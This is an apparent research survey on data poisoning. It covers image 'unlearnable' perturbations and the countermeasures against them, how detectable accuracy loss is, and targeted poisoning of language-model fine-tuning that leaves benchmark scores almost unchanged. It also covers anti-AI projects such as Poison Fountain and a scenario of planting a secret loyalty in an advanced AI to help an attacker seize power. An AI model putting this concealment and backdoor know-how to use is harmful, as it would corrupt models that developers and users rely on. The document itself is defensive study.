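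This also explains why perturbing every bird in CIFAR-10 did more harm than perturbing twice as many images at random. Yu and colleagues compared random and whole-class perturbation with equal numbers of perturbed images, adding the synthetic blocks to half of CIFAR-10 in both cases. When they chose the half at random, ResNet-18 reached 92.9% accuracy, slightly more than the 92.4% it reached when trained on the clean half alone. When they perturbed all the images of five classes, it reached 93.2% on the clean classes but 2.9% on the perturbed ones, an average of about 48%. The training set then contained no clean images of the perturbed classes, so the network did not have to learn to recognize them by their content.

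Perturbing a whole class may not stop a network from learning to recognize it if the class makes up a small part of the data. Zhu and colleagues perturbed one class of CIFAR-100, or 1% of the images. Seven of nine methods lowered accuracy on that class from 88% to between 1% and 26%, but autoregressive noise left it at 90% and another method at 86%. On CIFAR-10, where one class is a tenth of the data, all nine methods lowered accuracy on the perturbed class to 4% or less. A network trained on CIFAR-100 may learn features from the 99 clean classes that let it recognize the hundredth before it learns a weak shortcut.

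These tests are indirect because they measure accuracy after training. None of them tracks the loss on clean and perturbed images separately during training, which would directly test whether the network learns the patterns first and learns the real features only while the loss on clean images remains high.

One result does not fit the derivation. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 91.16% accuracy for a network trained on a clean half of the data, and apparently only 69.68% when perturbed examples were added to that half. An ordinary shortcut should not cause this drop, since the network could still fit the clean half. If other researchers reproduce the result, these perturbations must interfere with what the network learns from clean images, as gradient canceling does.

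## Restoring learning from perturbed datasets

Someone who collects a perturbed dataset can change the training objective, process the images before training or use clean data from elsewhere. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) note in *APBench* that newer defences have challenged researchers' earlier view that such perturbations are difficult to counteract.

Most countermeasures exploit a property of the perturbations, which may be small, too fine to survive heavy processing, simple enough for a linear model to find, or unlike anything in natural images. Others exploit public access to the tool that makes the perturbations.

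### Training against the worst small change

In adversarial training, a network learns to classify each image correctly even after the most harmful small change. For every batch, the trainer searches within a radius ρ of each image for the change that most increases the current loss, then updates the weights using the changed images. Researchers developed the method to protect trained models from adversarial examples.

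Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove that it also counteracts perturbed training data. If the owner moved each image by at most r, the original lies within r of the published version. A network that is right about everything within r of the published image is therefore right about the original. In terms of average loss, for any classifier f and any ρ ≥ r,

clean loss of f ≤ worst-case loss of f within ρ of the published images.

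The trainer can lower the right-hand side without any clean images. The guarantee covers every perturbation method that stays within the radius. However, it applies to the whole distribution of images rather than a finite training set, and it is useful only if the trainer can make the worst-case loss small.

Tao and colleagues explain the mechanism with a two-class problem. Each input has one strong feature, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and many weak features, which average only +η and −η. An owner who may shift every feature by 2η can make all the weak ones point to the wrong class. Suppose η is 0.01, the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 1, and there are 40,000 weak features. The best classifier for the clean data then labels 98.7% of clean inputs correctly, while the best classifier for the perturbed data labels only 9.0% of them correctly. Adversarial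 training makes the classifier ignore the weak features, since a change of 2η can always reverse them, and the strong feature alone is enough to label 84.1% of clean inputs correctly.

The results on CIFAR-10 look much the same. Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on data perturbed by six methods, with changes of up to 8/255. Ordinary training gave between 9.40% and 61.35% accuracy on clean images, and adversarial training gave between 82.84% and 86.74%. On clean training data, ordinary training gave 94.62% and adversarial training gave 85.18%. The perturbations hardly lowered the accuracy of adversarial training, so the remaining loss of about nine points comes from adversarial training itself.

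The trainer usually has to guess r, but the guess doesn't have to be exact. In another test, where the owner's changes had a length of up to 0.5, the best r was between about 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the method. Setting r too high lowered accuracy slightly, while setting it too low left much of the damage.

The kind of change allowed also matters. Tao and colleagues used images with a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 picture, either of which reveals the class. Networks learn only the digits, and earlier researchers had failed to prevent this by allowing small changes everywhere. Tao and colleagues instead allowed any change to the digit and none to the picture. A VGG-16 network then reached 91.2% accuracy on images with randomized digits, up from 49.1%. But they knew where the shortcut was, and someone training on scraped data would not know this.

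Adversarial training with a ten-step search also takes roughly 11 times as much computation as standard training, because each weight update requires ten extra gradient computations.

### Compression

A much faster approach is to degrade the images until the perturbation disappears. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, convert images to greyscale or save them as low-quality JPEG files before training. Greyscale removes any pattern that depends on colour. JPEG represents each small block of pixels as a sum of coarse and fine patterns and rounds their strengths, using larger rounding steps for the finer ones. If the step is 100, for example, a fine pattern of strength 30 is rounded to zero, and it would still be rounded to zero if a perturbation had raised it to 45. Liu and colleagues tested 12 perturbation methods and found all of them vulnerable to this approach. Training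 took about a seventh as long as adversarial training.

The most useful common comparison comes from Huang, Styborski and colleagues, who trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several countermeasures. The table gives accuracy on clean test images. Their adversarial training used a radius of 4/255, and their compression combined greyscale with JPEG at quality 10. The table includes two perturbations not described above. Robust error-minimizing noise is generated using an adversarially trained surrogate, and the one-pixel method changes the same pixel in every image of a class, by any amount.

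| Perturbation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.86% | 89.57% | 82.40% |
| Error-minimizing | 32.53% | 89.31% | 82.12% |
| Error-maximizing | 12.45% | 85.67% | 81.10% |
| Synthetic blocks | 21.47% | 85.67% | 79.33% |
| Autoregressive | 10.95% | 72.94% | 82.83% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 18.91% | 34.45% | 80.04% |
| One-pixel | 27.24% | 20.10% | 72.14% |
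| CUDA | 21.89% | 48.58% | 21.94% |
| Imperfect restoration | 10.39% | 32.21% | 29.42% |

JPEG compression lowers accuracy by 11 points even on clean data, but for five of the eight perturbations it restores accuracy almost to that reduced level. It fails on the two methods that blur the images, probably because blurring also alters the coarse patterns that JPEG keeps.

Compression is less reliable on larger images. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy after compression was 71.58% with clean training data and 67.52% with robust error-minimizing noise, but only 33.70% with synthetic blocks and 3.58% with CUDA. Huang, Styborski and colleagues had strengthened the synthetic blocks to 16/255.

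### Projecting out linear patterns

Many perturbations are linearly separable, so a trainer can use a linear classifier to find them. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues do this as follows.

1. Fit a linear classifier to the perturbed images for 20 passes. On CIFAR-10 it has one weight vector for each of the ten classes.
2. Compute a matrix Q whose ten columns are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the same directions as the weight vectors.
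3. Replace each image x with x − QQᵀx, which removes its component in those directions.
4. Train the network on the result.

The projection removes ten of an image's 3,072 dimensions. It adds little computation because the trainer fits the linear classifier and projects the images only once. The table compares the method with adversarial training at a radius of 8/255, again for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

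| Perturbation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| Random noise, class-wise | 10.03% | 86.36% | 90.37% |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
| Synthetic blocks | 25.75% | 86.18% | 87.99% |
| One-pixel | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% |
| Neural tangent | 40.78% | 84.85% | 82.21% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
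| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 7.96% | 85.32% | 14.74% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |
| One-pixel with error-minimizing | 20.11% | 12.22% | 39.43% |

Projection works better than adversarial training when every image of a class has the same perturbation. It fails on autoregressive and error-maximizing noise, which a linear classifier cannot easily find in the perturbed images. Adversarial training fails against the one-pixel method because the change to that pixel can be far larger than the radius used in training. Neither countermeasure works well when the one-pixel method is combined with error-minimizing noise.

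### Purification with a model of clean images

Projection uses only the perturbed images. A trainer who also knows what clean images look like can try to reconstruct each image. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs tends to lose details that its compressed representation cannot capture. The trainer can also add noise to the perturbed image and then remove it with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps.

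The added noise is not enough on its own. Suppose a class-wise pattern moves each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image up or down by 8, and the trainer adds noise with a standard deviation of 25. The pattern can't be detected from any single value, but the sum of all the shifts, each taken with the right sign, is still about 18 times the typical size of the noise in that sum. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, training with random noise of up to 8/255 raised accuracy by only one or two points for most perturbations. Purification therefore depends on the model rebuilding the image without the pattern, which it can do because it learned from clean images.

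Sandoval-Segura and colleagues mention diffusion models among the existing countermeasures and describe their own projection as simpler and requiring less computation. Purification with a diffusion model also requires clean images of a similar kind, or a model already trained on them. It may work poorly on blurred images, since ordinary photographs are often slightly blurred and a model trained on them may leave the blur in place.

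### Learning from the protection tool

If the owner uses a public tool, the trainer can run it on other images to get pairs of clean and perturbed versions. A network can then learn to map perturbed images back to clean ones. *BridgePure* (2024) argues that even a limited leak of such pairs can break a protection tool whose workings are secret.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, used pairs differently, to make a face recognition system insensitive to the perturbations. They studied Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that people use to perturb their photographs before posting them, so that a system trained on the photographs will misidentify those people in later, unperturbed ones. The system converted each photograph into features and gave a new photograph the name of the person in its collection whose photograph had the closest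 features. It misidentified 55–77% of new photographs of people who had used the tools, compared with 8% for everyone else.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then ran the tools on photographs of half of the 530 celebrities in their dataset and trained the feature network on both the original and altered versions. The error rate for people who used the tools was no higher than average, even though none of them appeared in the training pairs. This is easier than adversarial training because the network has to withstand only one fixed method instead of the worst possible change.

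Using the resistant network did not have to reduce accuracy either. A system could run its most accurate network first and use the resistant one only when the first network's confidence was low, which happened with under 2% of clean images. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also trained a detector on pictures of 25 people. On pictures of 20 other people, it found 99.8% of the perturbed pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were perturbed.

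### Adding a few clean images

Leaving a fifth of CIFAR-10 clean restores most of a network's accuracy, and much less is often enough. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) reports results for three of its own perturbations. Accuracy was between 75.6% and 84.2% when a perturbation covered 95% of the training images, and between 82.2% and 89.2% when it covered 90%. A trainer with 2,500 clean images can therefore undo most of the damage from poisoning the other 47,500, although some of this accuracy comes from the clean images themselves.

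*Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) claims that its perturbation still works when the trainer adds clean data. If this is true, the perturbation must be more than an ordinary shortcut.

### Perturbations designed to survive countermeasures

Owners have responded by designing perturbations to withstand particular countermeasures. Robust error-minimizing noise, for example, was robust only to the kind of training its designers had anticipated. In a test by Huang, Styborski and colleagues, the noise was made to withstand adversarial training at a radius of 4/255, and training at that radius gave 34.45% accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a radius of 8/255 and other settings of their own, and reached 87.07%. Compression gave 80.04%.

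Imperfect restoration has held up better. After blurring the images of a class as in CUDA, the owner fits a second filter that predicts each original pixel from the blurred pixels around it, by choosing the weights α that minimize

Σ (y − αᵀη)²,

where y is the original pixel and η is the blurred patch. Applying this filter makes the pictures sharper, but some distortion remains, because a blurred patch does not contain enough information to recover the original pixel in every case. The distortion is different for each class and so reveals the label. On a standard measure of similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, the ImageNet pictures scored 0.775, compared with 0.561 for CUDA.

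Tao and colleagues' guarantee gives little protection here, since these filters can change a pixel by much more than the radius used in adversarial training. On 100 ImageNet classes, adversarial training restored accuracy to only 22.10%, compared with 69.76% on clean data. On the CIFAR-10 version, self-supervised training achieved the highest accuracy of any tested method, at 43.24%.

However, these tests used only general countermeasures. A trainer who knew the method and had the original of one published picture could try to work out the filter for its class. On ImageNet the combined filter has at most 361 weights, while a picture of 224 × 224 pixels provides about 50,000 equations for them. Knowing the filter might not be enough to restore full accuracy, because reversing a filter's effect is harder than estimating the filter.

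### What a certificate of unlearnability could cover

A poisoning method that defeats a list of countermeasures may still fail against a better one. Certified unlearnability would be a proof that no model trained on the published data can exceed a certain accuracy on clean data. For small perturbations, Tao and colleagues' theorem limits what such a proof could establish.

Everything within r of a published image lies within 2r of the original. Suppose a trainer finds the classifier with the lowest possible worst-case loss within r of the published images. Then

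its clean loss ≤ the lowest worst-case loss any classifier can achieve within 2r of the original images.

If some classifier of the same type can withstand changes of 2r on clean data, no perturbation of size r can make the data unlearnable for this trainer, which has unlimited data and optimizes perfectly. Real training may do worse. But a certificate of unlearnability that covered every possible trainer would require images that no classifier could classify robustly.

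A practical certificate therefore has to assume limits on what the trainer does. It might cover only one architecture, or only networks whose weights are close to those of the owner's surrogate. It would not apply to someone who compressed the images or started from a network that had already learned good features from other data. No certificate could limit the accuracy of a trainer who has enough clean images to ignore the perturbed ones.

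### The trainer moves last

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that the trainer has the advantage whatever perturbation method the owner uses, because the trainer acts second. The owner perturbs a picture once, before publishing it, and cannot change copies that others have already collected. The trainer can keep those copies until a new countermeasure appears, which then works on all of them. Improved perturbations protect only new pictures, so this is not an arms race in the usual sense.

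In one test, a person had protected half of their photographs with the original version of Fawkes and the other half with a stronger update. The update alone caused a 100% error rate in one recognition system, but the mixture reduced the rate to 6% because the system could match new pictures to the older half. A single unprotected photograph also greatly weakened the protection. Most people already have unprotected photographs online, and a trainer could use pictures from before the tools existed.

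The argument is strongest for faces, which change slowly enough that a photograph taken at 20 can identify someone at 30. Data that lose their value within a year or two need protection only for that long.

### A trainer who does not know

Many countermeasures require the trainer to suspect that the data has been perturbed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues claim that even an "oblivious" trainer, who knows nothing about the perturbations, will defeat them by switching to newer, better models. The April 2021 update to Fawkes failed against MagFace, a face recognition network published the month before. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces. In a separate test, adversarial examples designed to fool the leading ImageNet classifiers of 2015 had almost no effect on much later ones.

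These systems had all learned their features from other, unperturbed pictures. They used the protected photographs only as references to compare new ones with, so the owners of those photographs never controlled the training data. The result therefore does not show that waiting helps someone who trains a network from scratch on a fully perturbed dataset.

The evidence is less favourable to a trainer who doesn't know the data has been perturbed. Such a trainer might still use strong data augmentation, such as covering part of each image or blending two images together. Huang, Styborski and colleagues tested three such techniques on CIFAR-10. One raised accuracy on the one-pixel dataset to 85.27%, but under all three, accuracy stayed between 12% and 15% with autoregressive noise and between 10% and 17% with imperfect restoration. An unaware trainer could also avoid the damage by chance, for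 example by choosing self-supervised training, which defeats many perturbations designed for labelled data.

A trainer who suspects poisoning can check for some perturbations with little compute. Hapuarachchi and Xiong propose testing whether a linear classifier can separate the images unusually well. This test would detect error-minimizing noise but not autoregressive noise.

Someone who controls an entire published dataset can therefore ruin a network trained on it from scratch by ordinary methods, but the damage is hard to make permanent. Against most small perturbations, the right countermeasure already recovers all but about four to ten points of CIFAR-10 accuracy. Imperfect restoration still leaves a loss of about 50 points, but the owner of the pictures can rely on that loss only if nobody finds a better countermeasure while the pictures are still useful.

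## Whether a drop in accuracy would be noticed, and what attackers gain from it

Indiscriminate poisoning might be rare because it is easy to notice. Developers test their models on held-out data, and general damage lowers the score. A fall in accuracy is an obvious reason to suspect poisoning, and developers who suspect it can filter the data, return to an earlier model or retrain. Targeted poisoning hardly changes the score, so its effect may last as long as the model is in use. This makes it more useful to attackers, and those who reason this way will prefer it.

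Even if every step of this argument is right, it explains only why attackers would not try indiscriminate poisoning, not why attempts fail. The researchers who poisoned CIFAR-10 networks wanted accuracy to fall as far as possible and made no effort to hide the loss, yet with 3% poison a deep network often lost only a few points. Attackers' lack of interest may contribute indirectly to these failures, since people who don't want general damage have no reason to develop better ways of causing it.

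### How small a loss a test can reveal

Suppose a model has 95% accuracy on 10,000 test examples. The score depends partly on which examples happen to be in the test, and its standard error is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022,

or 0.22 percentage points. A five-point loss is about 23 times as large. The table shows how precision depends on the size of the test. The last column is the gap between two models, each tested on its own set of examples, that equals two standard errors and is therefore unlikely to be chance.

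| Test examples | Standard error of one score (points) | Gap equal to two standard errors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 1.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Testing both models on the same examples usually makes the comparison more precise, because they tend to find the same ones difficult.

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so anyone with a clean model for comparison would notice the losses of 5.54 and 13.73 points that Lu and colleagues caused in ResNet-18. The 0.16 points that the same network lost to label flipping would be indistinguishable from noise. An attacker can therefore hide a loss of about half a point from someone who has a clean model. Such a loss may still matter in practice, because a model that falls from 95% to 94.5% accuracy makes 10% more mistakes.

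The test data must also be clean. A developer who collects a fully perturbed dataset and sets part of it aside for testing would probably see a high score, because the shortcut predicts those labels too. The failure would appear only on pictures from elsewhere.

### Training a new model only once

Anyone who trains on CIFAR-10 can look up what accuracy to expect in published results. The developer of a large language model has no comparable baseline, because the corpus is often new and training the full-size model even once is expensive. Halder and colleagues could measure general damage only because they also trained a clean counterpart for comparison. To do the same, a developer would first have to know which documents to leave out.

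The previous model is a poor substitute for a clean version of the new one, since the new one is usually larger or trained on more data. Suppose the old model scored 80% on some benchmark, a clean new one would have scored 86%, and the poisoned one scores 83%. The developer sees a three-point improvement and has no reason to look for poison.

Developers also watch the loss curve, which plots the training loss at each step. A cluster of strange documents can make the loss jump, but poison scattered evenly through the corpus affects all parts of training about equally, so the curve may stay smooth.

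A developer can also check for damage by training a series of small pilot models and extrapolating their losses to predict the large model's loss. If poison raises the large model's perplexity from 20 to 21, its loss per token rises by ln(21/20), or about 0.049, so the prediction error must be smaller than that to reveal the damage. But if the pilot models were trained on samples of the same corpus, those samples contain the same share of poison, and the prediction already includes much of its effect.

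Pilot runs are more useful for comparing sources. A developer can train one small model with a given source and another without it, then test both on text known to be clean. This could expose a website full of poison, but probably not the same amount of poison spread over thousands of ordinary sites.

A general drop in accuracy is therefore easiest to notice on small, well-studied datasets and hardest to notice when pretraining large new models. Fine-tuning is closer to the easy case, because the developer can compare the model before and after.

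### Poison that leaves benchmark scores almost unchanged

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested how well targeted poison escapes such a comparison. They fine-tuned 12 language models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks, plus ten poisoned ones. The poisoned examples belonged to a different task, such as writing a poem from a title, and their answers contained something the attacker had chosen, such as the year 1997 or the name of a Central American country. The only trigger was a request for that task.

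On the poem task, the chosen content appeared in 38.8% of answers on average across all models and versions of the attack. In 11 of the 12 models, the best version succeeded more than 70% of the time. The content appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks.

Sun and colleagues then ran three standard benchmarks on every model before and after fine-tuning with one of the strongest versions of the attack. The average size of the change in scores was 1.0 percentage point, but the rises and falls nearly cancelled out. Nearly half the scores rose, and the largest change was an improvement of 3.4 points.

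The comparison used the model before any fine-tuning as its reference. Ordinary fine-tuning can also raise or lower a score, so a model fine-tuned on clean data was needed to isolate the poison's effect. Still, a developer who made the same comparison with the original model would have seen nothing alarming.

The training set also contained no clean examples of the poisoned task, so nothing in it contradicted the attacker's ten examples. Fine-tuning on many ordinary poems as well would probably weaken the attack, for the same reason that clean text on a subject weakens a false claim about it.

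Benchmarks can fail to detect poisoning even when it affects very important answers, because a benchmark can reveal a false claim a model has learned only if one of its questions depends on that claim. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, by planting false medical information in it. A small amount was enough to make models give harmful medical misinformation, yet those models did about as well as clean ones on common medical benchmarks.

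*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* similarly reports that poisoned fine-tuning data did not markedly lower scores on medical benchmarks.

Both studies also suggest ways to find targeted poison that ordinary scores miss. Alber and colleagues checked the models' statements against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. In the fine-tuning study, the poison noticeably shifted the models' weights, which might help a developer detect it.

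### How reliably targeted attacks succeed

An attacker who gives up general damage for a hidden effect still needs the attack to work. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that average success rates make targeted attacks look more dependable than they are. They tried to make ResNet-18 misclassify each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes as each of the nine other classes, a total of 900 attacks. For each attack, they perturbed 1% of the training images, kept the original labels and trained eight networks from different random weights.

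The attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, with 58.67% of them working in all eight networks and 17.44% working less than 40% of the time. Images that clean networks classified correctly throughout training were the hardest to attack. For some of the attacker's chosen classes, the success rate on these images was as low as 47.28%, compared with 93.83% for images that clean networks often misclassified.

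This matters most to an attacker with one particular target. A clear, typical stop sign is probably hard to make a classifier misread, but an attacker who will settle for any of a hundred signs can choose an easy one. Xu and colleagues estimate the difficulty in advance from a clean model. One of their measures uses the reachability threshold of Lu and colleagues, where the target is a model that misclassifies the chosen image. The estimates are meant for defenders, but an attacker with a similar model could calculate them too.

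The targeted attack also needs many poisoned images for what it achieves. Xu and colleagues perturbed 500 training images, one per cent of CIFAR-10, to change a single prediction. Engstrom and colleagues used 1,000 poisoned images to lower test accuracy by 14 points, or about 1,400 additional mistakes on 10,000 images. The two attacks follow different rules, and Xu and colleagues allowed only changes too small for people to notice. But the indiscriminate attack caused far more mistakes per poisoned image. A targeted attacker gains the choice of mistake and a better chance of concealing it.

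An attack's success also depends on decisions the attacker doesn't control. In three of the models that Sun and colleagues poisoned, the average success rate was 43.1% when they trained a small set of added weights with LoRA, but 4.7% when they updated all the weights. In another comparison, computing the loss on the instructions as well as the answers reduced the success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%. The attacker's aim also mattered, with a success rate of 77.9% for inserting a year from a set range but 12.7% for inserting one of a set of people's names.

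Backdoors in pretraining avoid part of this problem, because the attacker chooses the trigger.

### Finding the cause of a lower score

A developer who notices a five-point drop in accuracy knows that something is wrong, but not that the data is poisoned. A programming error, a badly chosen learning rate or a batch of low-quality data that nobody tampered with could cause the same drop.

If poison is the cause, the developer still has to find it. If one of 1,000 sources is responsible, the developer can train on half of them, see whether the damage remains, and keep halving the set of possible sources. This takes about ten training runs, which may be affordable if the damage also appears in small pilot models. The search fails if the poison comes from many sources at once, because each half contains some.

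Filters may not solve the problem either. Sever, the gradient-based filter, had only limited success against gradient canceling. Language models cannot yet dependably recognize subtly wrong text and code. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six of them found errors in deliberately corrupted documents. The models' agreement with human judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The human judges agreed with one another at 0.92.

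Returning to an earlier model is more reliable, if that model is clean. It restores the old performance, but the developer loses whatever the new training was meant to add.

### Attackers who gain from visible damage

The argument from detection treats an attack as a failure once the developer notices it, which depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker gains b for each day that the effect lasts, the developer removes it after T days, and the attacker values the developer's trouble and expense at C. The attack is then worth

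b·T + C.

In an invented example, a hidden effect worth 1 a day yields 365 over a year, while general damage worth 5 a day yields 70 because the developer fixes it after two weeks. An attacker who cares only about the model's behaviour should choose the hidden effect, but one who wants to hurt the developer should choose general damage if C is more than 295.

C may be large when training is expensive. A rival company or a hostile state could benefit from ruining a training run even if the developer discovered the damage on the last day and never released the model. Such an attacker would count the developer's decision to retrain as part of the harm, and would also benefit from poison that only slows learning, as some adaptive poison does.

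Owners who want to stop others from training on their data may want the damage to be obvious, because they succeed if a company finds the dataset useless and abandons it. *Train in Vain* (2026) proposes a method for making code datasets useless for training while keeping the code working. In its comparisons, earlier methods generally had little effect unless all the data was poisoned, and in some settings the poisoned models did better than a model trained on clean data.

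The new method reportedly works when 1% of the data is poisoned. The code model StarCoderBase did about as well after fine-tuning on the partly poisoned data as it had before, so the developer gained almost nothing from the training. If other researchers can reproduce this result, it would be an important exception to the general weakness of small poison budgets. However, it concerns fine-tuning, where there is less clean data to outweigh the poison than in pretraining.

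Some opponents of AI want to waste developers' resources without changing a model. They run crawler tarpits, programs that trap a web crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a crawler finished an ordinary site after 395 requests. In a tarpit called Iocaine, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 requests.

### Poison Fountain's aims and its measured reach

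The clearest public attempt to damage AI models generally is Poison Fountain. Futurism reported in January 2026 that the project's organizers want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they regard as a threat to humanity. They invite website owners to pass a practically endless supply of corrupted text and code to the crawlers that collect training data. Futurism added that it was unclear how many people would take part and how easily AI companies could filter out the material. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider online movement that also aims to make future models less useful.

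Zhang and colleagues measured what the project produces and how far it gets. They collected 2,000 responses from the service and checked 322 usable documents by hand. They found at least one defect in 68.0% of these documents, such as broken logic, a false factual claim or a call to a software function that does not exist, and found none in the rest.

A public reproduction of the filters behind StarCoder2's training data kept 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. These filters check a file's format and structure, not whether its code is correct. Filters for web text can be just as superficial. A small change in punctuation raised the share of one tarpit's pages that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

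However, very little of the project's output appears to have reached public archives. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies text for many training sets, and found 14 Poison Fountain pages in its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026. All 14 came from the developer's own site, and the archive had no record of the one independent site they checked. They also found 550 pages from two tarpits, one of which had contributed a single page to FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset.

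These are minimum figures, because the researchers checked only sites that people had disclosed on Reddit. AI companies also run their own crawlers and don't publish what they collect. But 14 pages is far less than a damaging share. If each page holds 1,000 tokens, poisoning 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus would take ten million pages.

The kind of poison matters as well as the amount. A popular programming function, unlike a rare trigger, appears in many clean documents, and these would probably outweigh a few hundred misuses of it. Errors about obscure functions might have more effect. Zhang and colleagues traced the material through collection and filtering but did not measure its effect on a trained model. In the project's Reddit community, 39.5% of discussions nevertheless included claims that the project works, while 16.3% included doubts.

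### What is known about attackers' preferences

Poison Fountain shows that some people want to cause general damage, but there is no reliable count of how many attackers want general damage and how many want targeted damage. Taxonomies that separate attacks on availability from attacks on integrity show that both goals are possible, but not how often attackers pursue each one.

Research papers are a biased sample, because many researchers, like Fendley and colleagues, count normal performance on clean data as part of a successful attack. Graf and colleagues list degrading a model's quality as one of two main aims, alongside influencing its users. But their examples of degradation are making a model comply with harmful requests and answer certain phrases with nonsense, neither of which requires the model to become worse in general.

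Attackers who want to influence people have a good reason to keep the model useful, because propaganda works by spreading particular beliefs and nobody will consult a model that answers badly. DFRLab's *AI Poisoning* (April 2026) reported finding propaganda from two state-adjacent networks, Pravda and Glassbridge, in Common Crawl, and signs that language models had absorbed some of it. The propaganda's presence in the archive does not prove that anyone put it there to poison models.

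An attacker has even more reason to preserve quality in a scenario from Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note its author describes as rough. In this scenario, the attacker gives an advanced AI system a secret loyalty so that it will later help the attacker seize power. Making the system worse in general would defeat the plan, because the system has to be capable and people have to trust it.

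Poisoning of either kind was a minor interest among the public opponents of AI whom Zhang and colleagues studied. Of the 3,312 Reddit posts they identified about actions against AI, only 4.6% concerned data poisoning, not counting tools that protect images. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in its community.

Even if attackers clearly preferred targeted attacks, fear of detection might not be the reason. Planting a backdoor has taken a few hundred documents in experiments so far, while lowering a large model's general quality seems to take a substantial share of its training data. An attacker who didn't care about being noticed might still choose the backdoor because it needs less poisoned data.
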